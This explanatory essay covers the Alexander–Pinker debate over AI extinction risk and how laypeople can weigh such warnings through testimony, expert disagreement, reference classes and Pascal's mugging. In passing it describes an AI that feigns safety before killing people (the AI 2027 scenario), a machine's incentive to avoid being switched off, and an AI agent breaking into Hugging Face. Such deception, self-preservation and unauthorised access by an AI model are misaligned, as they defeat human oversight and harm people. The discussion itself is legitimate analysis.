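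In 2022 Pinker argued about language models with Alexander, Scott Aaronson, Gary Marcus and others. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, then a leading model, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Pinker's own research may partly explain his view. *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) is sympathetic to him and points to his long study of the detailed mechanisms that produce regular and irregular verbs. Someone who has spent years studying such mechanisms will want to know how a superintelligence is supposed to work.

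During that debate Pinker mocked the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* also appeared on the Alignment Forum, where readers were dismayed. One, who loved his books, complained that he had debated AI for years without showing that he knew about instrumental convergence. Another thought he might never have come across it, since good introductions were scarce. But Pinker had already discussed the danger with Stuart Russell on a Future of Life Institute podcast, so he had at least had a chance to hear the argument from someone who knew it well.

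The readers were right that the remark misses its target, because instrumental convergence does not require a machine to lust after anything.

By 2023 Pinker was criticising the community as well as its conclusions. In a passage reprinted in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he called its discussions "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and the history of technology. He accused it of "a bad epistemic habit", stacking one dubious assumption on another. Karnofsky and others had made the same complaint about theory and evidence. Pinker was still willing to discuss the subject, and around the same time he debated alignment by email with Richard Hanania, who published the exchange as *Pinker on alignment and intelligence* and said such conversations had shifted his own views quite a bit.

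### The challenge and the replies

On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker, offering to meet him "anywhere, anytime". Six days later, Pinker replied in the magazine *Quillette* that he would "delope", a duelling term for firing into the ground. He thought formal debates with an audience vote reduce a complex question to two sides and reward clever put-downs, and that the result depends on who buys tickets. He had done only one, in which an opponent, Malcolm Gladwell, opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he didn't think anyone had learned much.

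In his reply of 6 October, Alexander accepted that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said that had not been his purpose. He wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage, ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence, and watch him squirm. Pinker used the taunt as the heading for the first part of his November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

Pinker was right about the format, and Alexander said so. A live debate would have made it harder for Pinker to ignore an awkward point, but letters gave both men time to look things up.

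### Whether intelligence is one quantity

In the September letter, Pinker first argues that people who fear AI treat intelligence as "a quantity of power". He says they imagine a line that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, then extend it to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

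Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He says he needs no more philosophical notion of intelligence than that. If this trend continues, he argues, AI will at some point become more intelligent than humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will do so just below the human level.

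Alexander then defends the idea that intelligence is one thing. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this *g*. Pinker has written about *g* himself. Alexander cites studies that found something similar in rats, in primates and across animal species. He sees it in AI too, because the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

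These studies weaken Pinker's argument less than they seem to, because abilities can rise together and still be very uneven. Suppose many people take ten tests, and scores on any two have a correlation of 0.3. The best single summary then accounts for 37 percent of the variation in scores, since (1 + 9 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.37. The other 63 percent consists of particular strengths and weaknesses. A common factor is therefore compatible with Pinker's claim that every intelligent system is better at some problems than at others. Nathan Lambert's description of AI as brilliant at mathematics and poor at intuition fits both views.

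Alexander's conclusion also doesn't depend on *g*. Even if intelligence were a hundred separate skills and AI improved at each at a different speed, it could still eventually surpass humans at all of them. The premise requires only that AI eventually acquire every skill essential to taking power. With a common factor, AI would acquire these skills sooner and at more similar speeds.

The remaining question is whether some essential skill will stay out of reach, and Pinker's second point is the better one here. Thinking faster does not make a cell culture grow faster. An AI designing a virus, or designing a factory that could run without people, would have to test its designs, which would take time and might attract attention. This is a reason to doubt MIRI's picture of a nation of scientists working at ten thousand times normal speed, since many of them would often be waiting for results.

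Humans also learn only by observation and experiment, and they still drove other species to extinction, so this limit is not a reason to feel safe. A machine can outdo the best humans while being far from knowing everything, so MIRI's case does not assume "perfect omniscience".

### The predictions of 2019 to 2023

Alexander also says that Pinker has doubted at every stage that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was, and he gives three examples.

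The first dates from 2019, around the time of GPT-2. The next comes from the 2022 debate. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could fail at questions such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do this addition. Alexander writes that by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe the flow of liquids and gases.

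The last example is from an early 2023 interview in which Pinker pointed out that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening had also been alive in the afternoon. He said of the technology's future, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Alexander answers with a graph of what AI has done since. By one common measure, the length of the tasks AI can complete, the forecast was badly wrong. If that length doubles every seven months, as METR had found, it grows nearly eightyfold between February 2023 and October 2026. Pinker could object that longer tasks are not the same as more intelligence, but then no one can check his forecast without some other measure.

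This list, like the one Ben Garfinkel drew up against Yudkowsky, is about how far to trust the forecaster and does not refute an argument. It counts for more than such lists usually do because Pinker's forecasts seem to have come from the theory under dispute. If language models are mechanisms suited to some problems and not others, it was reasonable to expect that more text and computing power would not fill their gaps in common sense, but many of those gaps closed. Pinker can still claim that every system has limits, but he has less reason than he had in 2022 to think he knows where they are.

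Pinker still held the theory in November. Hollis Robbins sums up his position in the essay as the view that intelligence is a mechanism, "not an elixir".

### Goals, electricity and odds

The two men also disagree about much else. Robbins (2026) reviews their disputes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, who awards points to each side. It is still a useful guide to what they were arguing about. The table draws on it, the letters, and Pinker's 2022 remarks.

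| Question | Pinker | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Might AI seek power that nobody meant it to have? | A tool has no lust for domination | AI can acquire goals its builders did not intend |
| Does AI's need for chips and electricity protect people? | Yes, because people make both | No, because people will hand over power |
| How likely is extinction? | Such odds are "moods with decimal points" | About 25 to 30 percent |
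| Should anyone worry that AI suffers? | The concern is "depraved" | Yes, since models contain a "pain vector" |
| What should governments do? | Require safeguards, including liability for harm | Limit computing power |

The table's row about electricity relates to premise 4 of MIRI's argument, on which the two sides are closer than the table suggests. Pinker is right that an AI which killed everyone today would soon stop working. But the passage from *AI 2027* that opens his November essay addresses this. In that scenario, the AI first appears to be safe, cures most diseases and ends poverty. It covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and only then kills people. So Alexander and his co-authors agree with Pinker that the AI would need its own industrial base, but they disagree with him about whether people would let it build one. That depends on how companies and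 governments behave, which a psychologist is as qualified to discuss as a programmer.

The phrase "moods with decimal points" repeats Ian Duncan's complaint about p(doom), and neither gives a reason to think the odds are low.

The dispute over whether AIs can suffer has no bearing on the risk of extinction, because an AI could be harmless or deadly whether or not it feels pain. According to Robbins, Alexander compares people who doubt that machines can suffer to the surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic.

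### Who insulted whom

In his second post on 20 September, which Pinker quotes, Alexander accused Pinker of a series of personal attacks. He wrote that Pinker's main contributions had been "to say, or to boost other people saying," that people fear AI only because they are male, that nobody should trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles", that they are paranoid, and that others should laugh them out of the room.

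Pinker denied ever calling Alexander names such as "paranoid". He wrote that he had criticised claims about AI and that Alexander was taking this personally. He apologised for any accidental offence and called Alexander's integrity "inspiring", but he stood by "preposterous" as a description of most doomsday scenarios, starting with the paperclip machine.

Both accounts could be accurate. Alexander complained about what Pinker had written or shared about "us", whereas Pinker denied only that he had called Alexander names in his own writing. Someone who shares a post containing an insult did not write the insult, and may have another reason for sharing the post. But a famous professor can bring the post readers its writer would not have reached alone.

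The charge about men has some basis in Pinker's own writing. He has long argued that people who imagine a conquering AI are projecting male psychology onto machines, and he joked in *Enlightenment Now* that women are already an advanced intelligence without the urge to conquer. That is a claim about why people hold a belief as well as about AI, but it does not say that people fear AI only because they are male. In his 2023 passage, he also went beyond ideas by criticising the community's habits and mentioning its "membership" in an aside. But the reason he gave for that criticism concerned how the community argues.

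A critic can make one of the two kinds of attack without the other. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) dismissed "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in the subtitle, then defended Jacob Coxon against people spreading falsehoods about his career.

Alexander did not clearly separate criticism of Pinker's writing from criticism of Pinker. He called the writing "dishonorable", but he also announced that after answering the arguments he would "move on to directly impugning your honor", which is by his own description an attack on the man. He had once taken a different approach. In a passage preserved on *Steven Pinker*, a page of quotations, he told readers who had lost respect for Pinker over AI that respect did not matter. They should treat him as "a black box" that produces arguments, keep the good ones and throw away the rest.

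By that earlier standard, Alexander's answer to the first argument is what a critic should write, and the part about honour is unnecessary. His anger is easier to understand if Pinker did help spread insults about him and his friends. But the community asks its critics to address the argument whatever they think of the people making it, and judging by their letters, Pinker was more polite than Alexander.

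### What the longer essay added

Pinker's November essay is more than six times as long as his September letter, and its opening is clearly better in one respect. In September his example of a preposterous scenario was the paperclip machine, a thought experiment that nobody offers as a forecast. The November essay started with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write. Pinker also linked to Alexander's stated odds, including the one-in-five figure in *My AI Opinions* (2026). Alexander had published that list of opinions in June because someone had misrepresented his views. Pinker remarked that these odds make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028.

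Pinker still made a mistake about dates. He noted that Alexander had given none for extinction, then offered 2027, "about six weeks from now", as the scenario's most likely year. But 2027 was its most likely year for someone to build human-level AI. In the passage Pinker had just quoted, the killing takes place in mid-2030. A reader of his essay could easily conclude that the forecast was about to fail, when its deadline was more than three years away.

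Robbins's Rand declares Pinker the winner by two and a half points to one, but complains that both men have wasted their readers' time. In her view, they already agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. The first two agreements are important because they mean that Pinker is not dismissing AI safety and that Alexander is not asking him to accept MIRI's near-certainty. The third, on not banning AI, oversimplifies Alexander's position. Robbins herself reports that he sees only two acceptable futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than humans. He opposes a ban now, but would prefer a pause that every company and government joined.

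Robbins also complains that the public "sees a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they disagree about. Four days after the essay, Pinker discussed the subject on Michael Shermer's podcast. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, introduced the episode by asking whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where the estimates of extinction come from. None of these questions is about anyone's sex or lifestyle, but the first still suggests that the argument depends on a machine wanting power for its own sake, the misunderstanding that readers had complained about in 2022.

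Pinker had proposed a better test in September, when he wrote that bets should be about "verifiable predictions". Nobody could collect on a bet about extinction, but the two could bet on their dispute about intelligence. Pinker could list the mental tasks he expects AI to be unable to do in 2028, and Alexander could bet that it will do most of them. If Pinker won, there would be better reason to think that more computing power does not fill some gaps in intelligence. His point about experiments and his doubt that a very capable machine would want to harm anyone would still stand if he lost.

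## When it is reasonable to judge a risk argument without reading it

Nobody has time to study every warning about AI, pandemics, asteroids, nuclear war and government debt, so everyone dismisses some because of who gives them or how they sound. This is often reasonable, but it depends on what kind of claim the warning makes and what the listener could do about the danger.

### Arguments and testimony

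Someone who gives testimony asks others to take their word for it, but an argument has premises and inferences that others can check. Jacob Coxon's honesty and his time in the industry mattered when he wrote that AI executives express fear in private, because most readers could not check the claim. MIRI's researchers argue that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. Readers can examine that step for themselves, and its soundness does not depend on who makes it.

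In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gives an example of how facts about a speaker affect testimony. Someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes hears a voice describe the make and colour of each passing car. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions until they look up and see that the speaker is blindfolded. If the speaker had instead argued that the next car would be red because the town's only dealer sells only red cars, the blindfold would not matter, and the listener could ask about the dealer.

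Doubting someone's word is a proper reply to a bare statement, but *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* points out that it is not a reply to an argument. Most warnings about AI contain both statements and arguments. A probability of extinction given without reasons is a bare statement. MIRI's case is mostly argument, but it relies on a premise about what training does to a system's goals. Few readers can judge that premise for themselves, and anyone who accepts it because MIRI's researchers say so is trusting their word.

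MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) accepts that a weird or crankish appearance counts against an idea, but adds a phrase rationalists use, "argument screens off evidence from authority". Someone who can judge an argument directly no longer needs to rely on who is making it, just as someone who can look out of the window doesn't need a forecast to know whether it is raining. The principle holds only as far as the listener can judge the argument. When they can judge it only partly, the speaker's authority is still useful evidence, and expertise also makes a speaker more likely to know of any evidence against their own case.

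### When a personal attack is a fallacy

An ad hominem argument attacks a person to discredit their view. The genetic fallacy is judging a belief only by its origin. Textbooks usually list both as errors, but Walton (2000), in *Case Study of the Use of a Circumstantial Ad Hominem*, holds that many personal attacks are reasonable, while others are weak and some are fallacious. The proper function of personal attacks is to lower a speaker's credibility. Northern newspapers in the 1860s called Abraham Lincoln dishonest and a baboon. The baboon insult has no bearing on his policies. If he had been dishonest, readers would have had a reason to doubt his promises, but not to doubt an argument whose premises they could check.

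Aikin (2025) argues in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments* that anyone who relies on another person's word has to assess that person's competence, sincerity and fairness. A personal attack is relevant if it concerns one of these. Yudkowsky's failed forecasts bear on his competence, and Anthropic's plan to sell shares bears on its executives' sincerity. The candles and choirs at a rationalist solstice ceremony are not evidence about anyone's competence or sincerity.

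*Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) describes a clear case of judging an idea by its origin. Researchers in Nazi Germany discovered that smoking harms bystanders, and when Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry emphasized that history. The history was true, but it did not make smoke any less harmful. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, however, Yudkowsky asks what determines a belief's reliability if its causes do not. People who cannot evaluate a chess move will trust one from the computer Deep Blue because they know how the program searches for moves. Origins matter most when nobody can check a belief directly, whereas people can check whether smoke makes bystanders ill.

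People seem to recognise unfair attacks. Garssen, in *Seemingly Unreasonable Ad Hominem Fallacies and Legitimate Personal Attacks*, reports a long series of experiments, run with two colleagues, in which participants consistently judged clear fallacies unreasonable, especially abusive personal attacks. But Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious bias can make an attack work even on someone who considers it unfair.

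In an experiment published in 2018, Ralph Barnes and colleagues showed 439 students and 199 other adults scientific claims, each paired with an attack on the evidence, an attack on the scientist, or both. Attacks on the scientist could lower people's opinion of a claim as much as attacks on the evidence, and an alleged conflict of interest could lower it as much as alleged fraud. This should worry everyone in the dispute over AI, because almost everyone who knows the subject well has some stake in it.

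Insults can also affect a debate without changing anyone's mind. Aikin suggests that they give the target a reason to leave and show onlookers how they will be treated if they sympathise. A researcher who is only curious about extinction risk may keep quiet after hearing colleagues laugh at "doomers". A LessWrong reader who doubts MIRI's argument may do the same after seeing how other members talk about critics.

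### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert first. He lists five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, credentials, interests, and track records, and the number of other experts who agree with each.

A layperson who can't judge the arguments can still watch how each expert responds to the other's. If one rebuts every point and the other leaves the rebuttals unanswered, the first probably knows more, though Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice. This test gives no clear result on AI. In the 2023 forecasters' debate, each side could restate the other's case and had replies to it.

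Agreement adds weight to a claim only if people reached it at least partly independently. Suppose that Ann, an expert, would believe a certain claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. Her belief doubles the odds that it is true (0.8 / 0.4 = 2). If a second expert, Bob, agrees, the odds are multiplied again by the probability that he agrees with Ann when she is right, divided by the probability that he agrees when she is wrong. If he is as good as Ann and judged independently, this ratio is also 2, so together they multiply the odds by four. If he believes whatever Ann believes, the ratio is 1 and he adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if he follows her only 40 percent of the time, as long as he is no more likely to do so when she is right. Even a thousand such followers would add nothing to the evidence from Ann's belief.

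It is reasonable to discount agreement among Berkeley rationalists who learned the case for AI risk from the same blog posts, because their opinions are not independent. That is a poor reason to discount Geoffrey Hinton, who came to the worry by another route, or the many academics in AI Impacts' surveys. The same discount applies to sceptics, so ten columnists who all borrowed their doubts from one famous scientist should not count as ten independent opinions.

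Credentials are also of limited help. Of the three people who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, two are very worried and one is not. The award certifies their skill at building neural networks, which is different from skill at foreseeing what a superintelligence would do. Goldman distinguishes experts in a strong sense, who know many true answers to a field's main questions, from experts in a weak sense, who know the evidence and what others have concluded from it. Many people are experts on AI risk in the weak sense. The two sides dispute, among other things, whether anyone is an expert in the strong sense. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, adds that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

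Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying. In AI, company employees own shares, safety groups depend on donors who fear AI, and Barnett and colleagues run a business that automates work. A layperson who ignored everyone with an interest would have hardly anyone left to listen to, so it makes more sense to give extra weight to statements against interest, such as Coxon's about his own employer. Goldman also warns that a whole field can exaggerate its findings to attract money, in which case agreement within the field is weaker evidence.

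Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Laypeople can use them because some claims that only experts can judge today will be easy for anyone to judge later. In 2001, few people could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Several predictions about technology can already be checked this way. By July 2025 any newspaper reader could see that the superforecasters had been too doubtful about AI's progress in mathematics, and anyone can see that the nanotechnology Yudkowsky predicted did not arrive by 2010.

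A forecast of extinction never becomes easy to check in this way because, although people can see it fail, nobody would be left to record that it had come true. A layperson has to rely on forecasters' track records on related questions, and in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on those questions had no correlation with estimates of extinction risk.

Goldman's tests therefore give a layperson good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of extinction and anyone who calls the danger a hoax, but they don't show which side is right. Applying them also takes some knowledge, since an outsider may not know who learned what from whom.

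### Learned helplessness and the visitors in robes

Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) gives a reason to resist even an argument one can't answer. It begins with a friend's complaint that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning that they would not accept an unwelcome conclusion even when the reasoning was valid. Alexander had the opposite problem. As a young man he read alternative histories by cranks and found each one convincing, then found the rebuttal convincing too. The histories contradicted one another, so they could not all be true. He concluded that he was too easy to persuade on such subjects and should not trust his own judgement about them.

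The reasoning is sound. If false histories convince a reader as often as true ones, finding a history convincing is no evidence that it is true, and the reader is better off staying with the standard account.

Three years later the web developer Maciej Cegłowski used Alexander's essay to argue against belief in AI risk. He did so in a talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), which he gave in Zagreb in October and published on his site, Idle Words. He asks his audience to imagine visitors in robes and beads who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour's talk their case seems unanswerable. A listener who takes the inside view, judging the claim by its own details, should join them. A listener who takes the outside view, judging it by how often claims of that kind have proved true, should notice that the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in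 unison.

Cegłowski took the outside view but also addressed the argument itself. He first set out six premises of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for worrying about superintelligence, in a fair summary that MIRI praised, and then gave eleven objections. One was that an AI without a body might have little power over people, just as Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, could not talk his cat into a carrier. MIRI answered that people are easier to persuade than cats, and that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to move the cat. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 also had no body. Another objection, which has held up better, was that Cegłowski doubted an industry unable to build a secure webcam could give a superintelligence perfect values. But that is a reason to expect AI projects to go wrong, so it offers little reassurance.

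The rest of the talk takes the outside view. Cegłowski calls belief in AI risk a religion for atheists, with an all-powerful being, an urgent deadline and a need for money. He thinks people who feel sure of "preposterous conclusions from a long chain of abstract reasoning" should not be running a culture. The talk still has admirers, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (June 2026) presented it to new readers.

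MIRI's main reply is that a useful objection should work better against false claims than against true ones. Anyone can mock a clown whether he says that 2 + 2 = 5 or that 2 + 2 = 4, but pointing out a contradiction works only against the false claim. MIRI also imagines the plant breeder Norman Borlaug predicting that he would save a billion lives. His listeners should have laughed if they took the outside view, since almost nobody in history could truthfully say such a thing.

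The example is weaker than it looks, because listeners who laughed at everyone who promised to save a billion lives would be right nearly every time. MIRI's better point is about the harm done in the rare cases when they are wrong. People can wait for results before believing a pioneer if experiments are easy to run, but a rule that is wrong once in a thousand cases may still be a bad rule if the first failure might kill everyone.

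### The choice of comparison class

The outside view also requires someone to decide which claims are "of that kind". A sceptic can point to many people who gave a date for the end of the world, such as the followers of the American preacher William Miller, who expected Christ to return in October 1844. In a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander complains that people keep offering him single examples of mistaken fears, most recently some rulers' fear of coffee, which turned out to be safe.

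Alexander answers with a list of dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco, lead in petrol, the painkiller OxyContin and al-Qaeda. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy's book *Warnings* (2017) describes more cases, including people who foresaw the flooding of New Orleans and Bernard Madoff's fraud. But a list of true warnings that people ignored is no better a sample than a list of false alarms. Neither can support a general rule unless someone shows which is more common. Alexander thinks that nobody has done this and that it may be impossible.

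Alexander found the same fault on his own side. Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had admired this story as a warning against calling superintelligence impossible, then saw that it has the same form as the story about coffee. Rutherford's mistake shows only that experts can be wrong, which everyone already knew.

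Several comparison classes are available, and each has a weakness.

| Comparison class | What it suggests about AI | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the world will soon end | The warning is almost certainly false | Nobody could have survived to record a true one |
| Fears about new habits and products, such as coffee and video games | The danger is probably exaggerated | The list leaves out tobacco and leaded petrol |
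| Warnings about products that made companies rich | The danger is probably real | People remember the warnings that proved true |
| Meetings between a species and a more intelligent one | The less intelligent one is in trouble | People build AI and can decide how to use it |
| Past progress in AI research | Dangerous AI is very far away | The rate of progress can change |

Robin Hanson used the last of these in 2012. He asked researchers who had worked in AI for about twenty years how far their specialities had advanced in that time. They estimated 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, covering the full distance would take 200 to 400 years, and Hanson concluded that at least a century probably remained. His calculation was careful and his reference class was highly relevant, but the rate changed. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*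 compares Yudkowsky and Soares's book to Hanson's estimate and expresses doubt that MIRI's approach gives a useful view of how far alignment research has come. If that doubt is justified, the book's pessimism about alignment could be mistaken in the same way as Hanson's estimate for AI.

### What reading the argument is worth

An invented example shows how the source, the argument and the reader's own scrutiny fit together. Suppose that someone's comparison class gives a warning a 1 percent chance of being true. They then learn that a persuasive case for it exists. Clever people can produce persuasive cases for false claims, so suppose that such a case would appear with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it were not. The chance that the danger is real rises to

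(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) = 2.9 percent.

Suppose the person, who has read nothing so far, now studies the case carefully. Suppose also that they will find a serious flaw with probability 0.5 if the danger is unreal and 0.1 if it is real, since even a good case for a real danger may contain a bad step. If they find no flaw, their estimate rises to 5.2 percent, and if they find one, it falls to 0.6 percent. The two results are almost equally likely, and the average of the two estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, is still 2.9 percent, so nobody should expect in advance that reading will make them more or less worried on average.

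The table repeats the calculation for someone who chose a different comparison class and so began with a different estimate.

| Starting estimate | After learning of a persuasive case | After reading, no flaw found | After reading, flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 25% | 37.5% | 6.3% |

A reader who starts by putting the risk at 10 percent and finds a serious flaw in the argument is still more worried than one who starts at 1 percent and finds none. This may be part of why two people can read the same book with equal care and still disagree by more than the book could change either person's estimate.

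The other probabilities matter as much as the starting estimate. In Alexander's learned helplessness, false claims come with persuasive arguments as often as true ones do, so the existence of a persuasive argument leaves the estimate at 1 percent. Reading the argument doesn't change the estimate either if the reader is no better at finding flaws in bad arguments than in good ones. MIRI's reply to Cegłowski implies that these probabilities do differ, because good arguments are easier to find for true conclusions. Alexander and MIRI can both be right about different readers. An engineer who has trained AI systems may spot a bad premise that a historian would miss, so the historian has less to gain from reading and more reason to rely on Goldman's tests.

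The value of taking an afternoon to learn whether to put the risk at 5.2 or 0.6 percent depends on what the reader could do with the answer. Imagine a government facing a possible disaster that would cost $1 trillion, and a $20 billion precaution that would halve the chance of it. At 2.9 percent, the precaution saves $14.7 billion on average, so the government would not buy it. If its advisers read the case and find no flaw, the average saving rises to $25.9 billion, which is $5.9 billion more than the precaution costs. The chance that they find no flaw is about 51 percent, so reading the case is worth roughly $3 billion on average, far more than the advisers' time costs.

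The government should buy the precaution if it cost $2 billion and refuse it if it cost $40 billion, whatever the advisers found. At either price, reading the argument is worth nothing because it could not change the decision. Most private citizens are in a similar position, since they have only one vote and don't run data centers. Columnists, legislators and AI researchers have far less excuse for judging the case by its source, because other people act on what they say.

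Readers can also rely on others who have examined the argument. The sceptical forecasters of 2023 studied the case for AI risk for weeks and remained sceptical. Their conclusion is useful testimony for someone who has read nothing, and so is the continued worry of the people who argued with them.

### Pascal's mugging

Large stakes make nearly any argument look worth reading, which is itself a reason for suspicion. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment Yudkowsky published in 2007, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if refused. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name a number so large that, even multiplied by the tiny chance that the threat is real, it outweighs five dollars. Someone who decides only by multiplying will hand over the money, and will do so again for the next stranger who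 makes the same threat.

Cegłowski accuses people who fear AI of reasoning this way, calling "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities" their hallmark. He quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines future happiness as tears of joy that refill the oceans every second for an immensely long time. With stakes like that, Cegłowski says, it would be irrational to work on malaria, war or anything else.

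The objection is a good one against anyone who relies on such numbers. It doesn't apply to MIRI, whose researchers think extinction is the most likely outcome, and it has little force against an estimate of a few percent. Householders insure against fires that have less than a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year. If extinction killed all eight billion people now alive, even the sceptical forecasters' median estimate of 0.12 percent would mean almost ten million deaths on average, without counting anyone in the future. One of those sceptics ended at 0.0001 percent, or about 8,000 deaths. At that level the danger looks like many others, and it can take priority only if trillions of future people count as well. Somewhere between these estimates, ordinary caution becomes a Pascal's mugging, and Alexander admits on Astral Codex Ten that nobody has a good theory of where.

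The size of the request also matters. Spending a few hours reading is a small thing to ask of someone when the claim might be true. High stakes can justify that reading without justifying a worldwide halt to advanced AI, which is a much larger request.

### Absurdity

Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* opens with its writer's astonishment at smart people who believe "things I find preposterous", such as Yudkowsky and the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. The writer had at least interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, though by the writer's account the interview "didn't go well".

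A claim seems absurd when it clashes with what the listener already believes, so the sense of absurdity is only as reliable as those beliefs. It is reliable for perpetual-motion machines, because people have centuries of experience with machines that stop. It is less reliable for a technology that keeps changing. In 2016 most people would have laughed at the idea that a computer would prove the Riemann hypothesis within ten years.

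A belief can also seem absurd because of other beliefs associated with it. Cegłowski says that people who accept AI risk must also accept tiny robots, resurrection of the dead and the settlement of the galaxy. MIRI replies that these beliefs are separate, and that someone can think alignment is important and galactic expansion is mostly a waste. Someone who holds many strange beliefs may well have poor judgement, which is a reason to trust their word less but not to reject the one belief they have argued for.

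Someone who gives a claim a 1 percent chance of being true because it sounds absurd has already counted the absurdity against it. If they then read the argument, find no flaw, and return to 1 percent because the claim still sounds absurd, they are counting the same evidence twice, and nothing they could have read would have changed their estimate.

### Whether believers act as if they believed

In November 2026 Wennerberg proposed a different test. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic despite putting the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. In a long, carefully qualified post, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote of a "very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally. Joe Bernstein, a *New York Times* reporter, asked what state of mind could produce such a response to the apocalypse. Wennerberg would be frantic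 in the researchers' place, but assumes they are sincere and does not try to judge whether they are right.

Aikin's article classes criticism of a mismatch between someone's claims and their actions as a form of ad hominem called *tu quoque* ("you too"). Such a mismatch is relevant to testimony because it can indicate whether the speaker is sincere. If a man says a bridge is about to collapse and then walks across it, onlookers may reasonably doubt that he means it.

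The mismatch is smaller than Wennerberg suggests. Wennerberg imagines believing in a 10 to 50 percent chance of human extinction next year, but Hubinger's figure covers ten years, and Shlegeris's includes wars and other damage that most people would survive. People in dangerous jobs also learn to speak calmly, as a surgeon does when telling a patient that an operation has a 10 percent chance of killing them. And some believers, such as Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, have made real sacrifices to act on their fears.

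Wennerberg also describes people who do behave as if the end were near. Members of the protest group Stop AI have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, and some lived in homeless shelters after moving to Oakland for the cause. Nobody doubts their sincerity, but Wennerberg thinks they "seem to have been driven a little bit mad". If calm believers seem insincere and frantic ones seem unhinged, no behaviour would count in favour of the warning. To make the test fair, critics would have to say beforehand what a sane and sincere person would do. Even believers disagree about that, as shown by their quarrel over whether safety researchers should quit the AI companies.

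The essay's more interesting suspicion is that researchers enjoy the drama. The *AI 2027* forecasters have also described a plan under which nobody builds superintelligence and life goes on much as before, but they give it a few short paragraphs and call it unrealistic. The plan they favour ends in 2040 with people drinking champagne at an End of the World party while they wait for a superintelligence that its makers finally consider safe. Someone who would be disappointed if life went on as normal may overestimate the chance of dramatic change, so a reader could reasonably trust their probabilities a little less.

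How people act is still evidence only of what they believe. In 1844, some of William Miller's followers left their crops to rot in the fields because they wrongly believed Christ was about to return.
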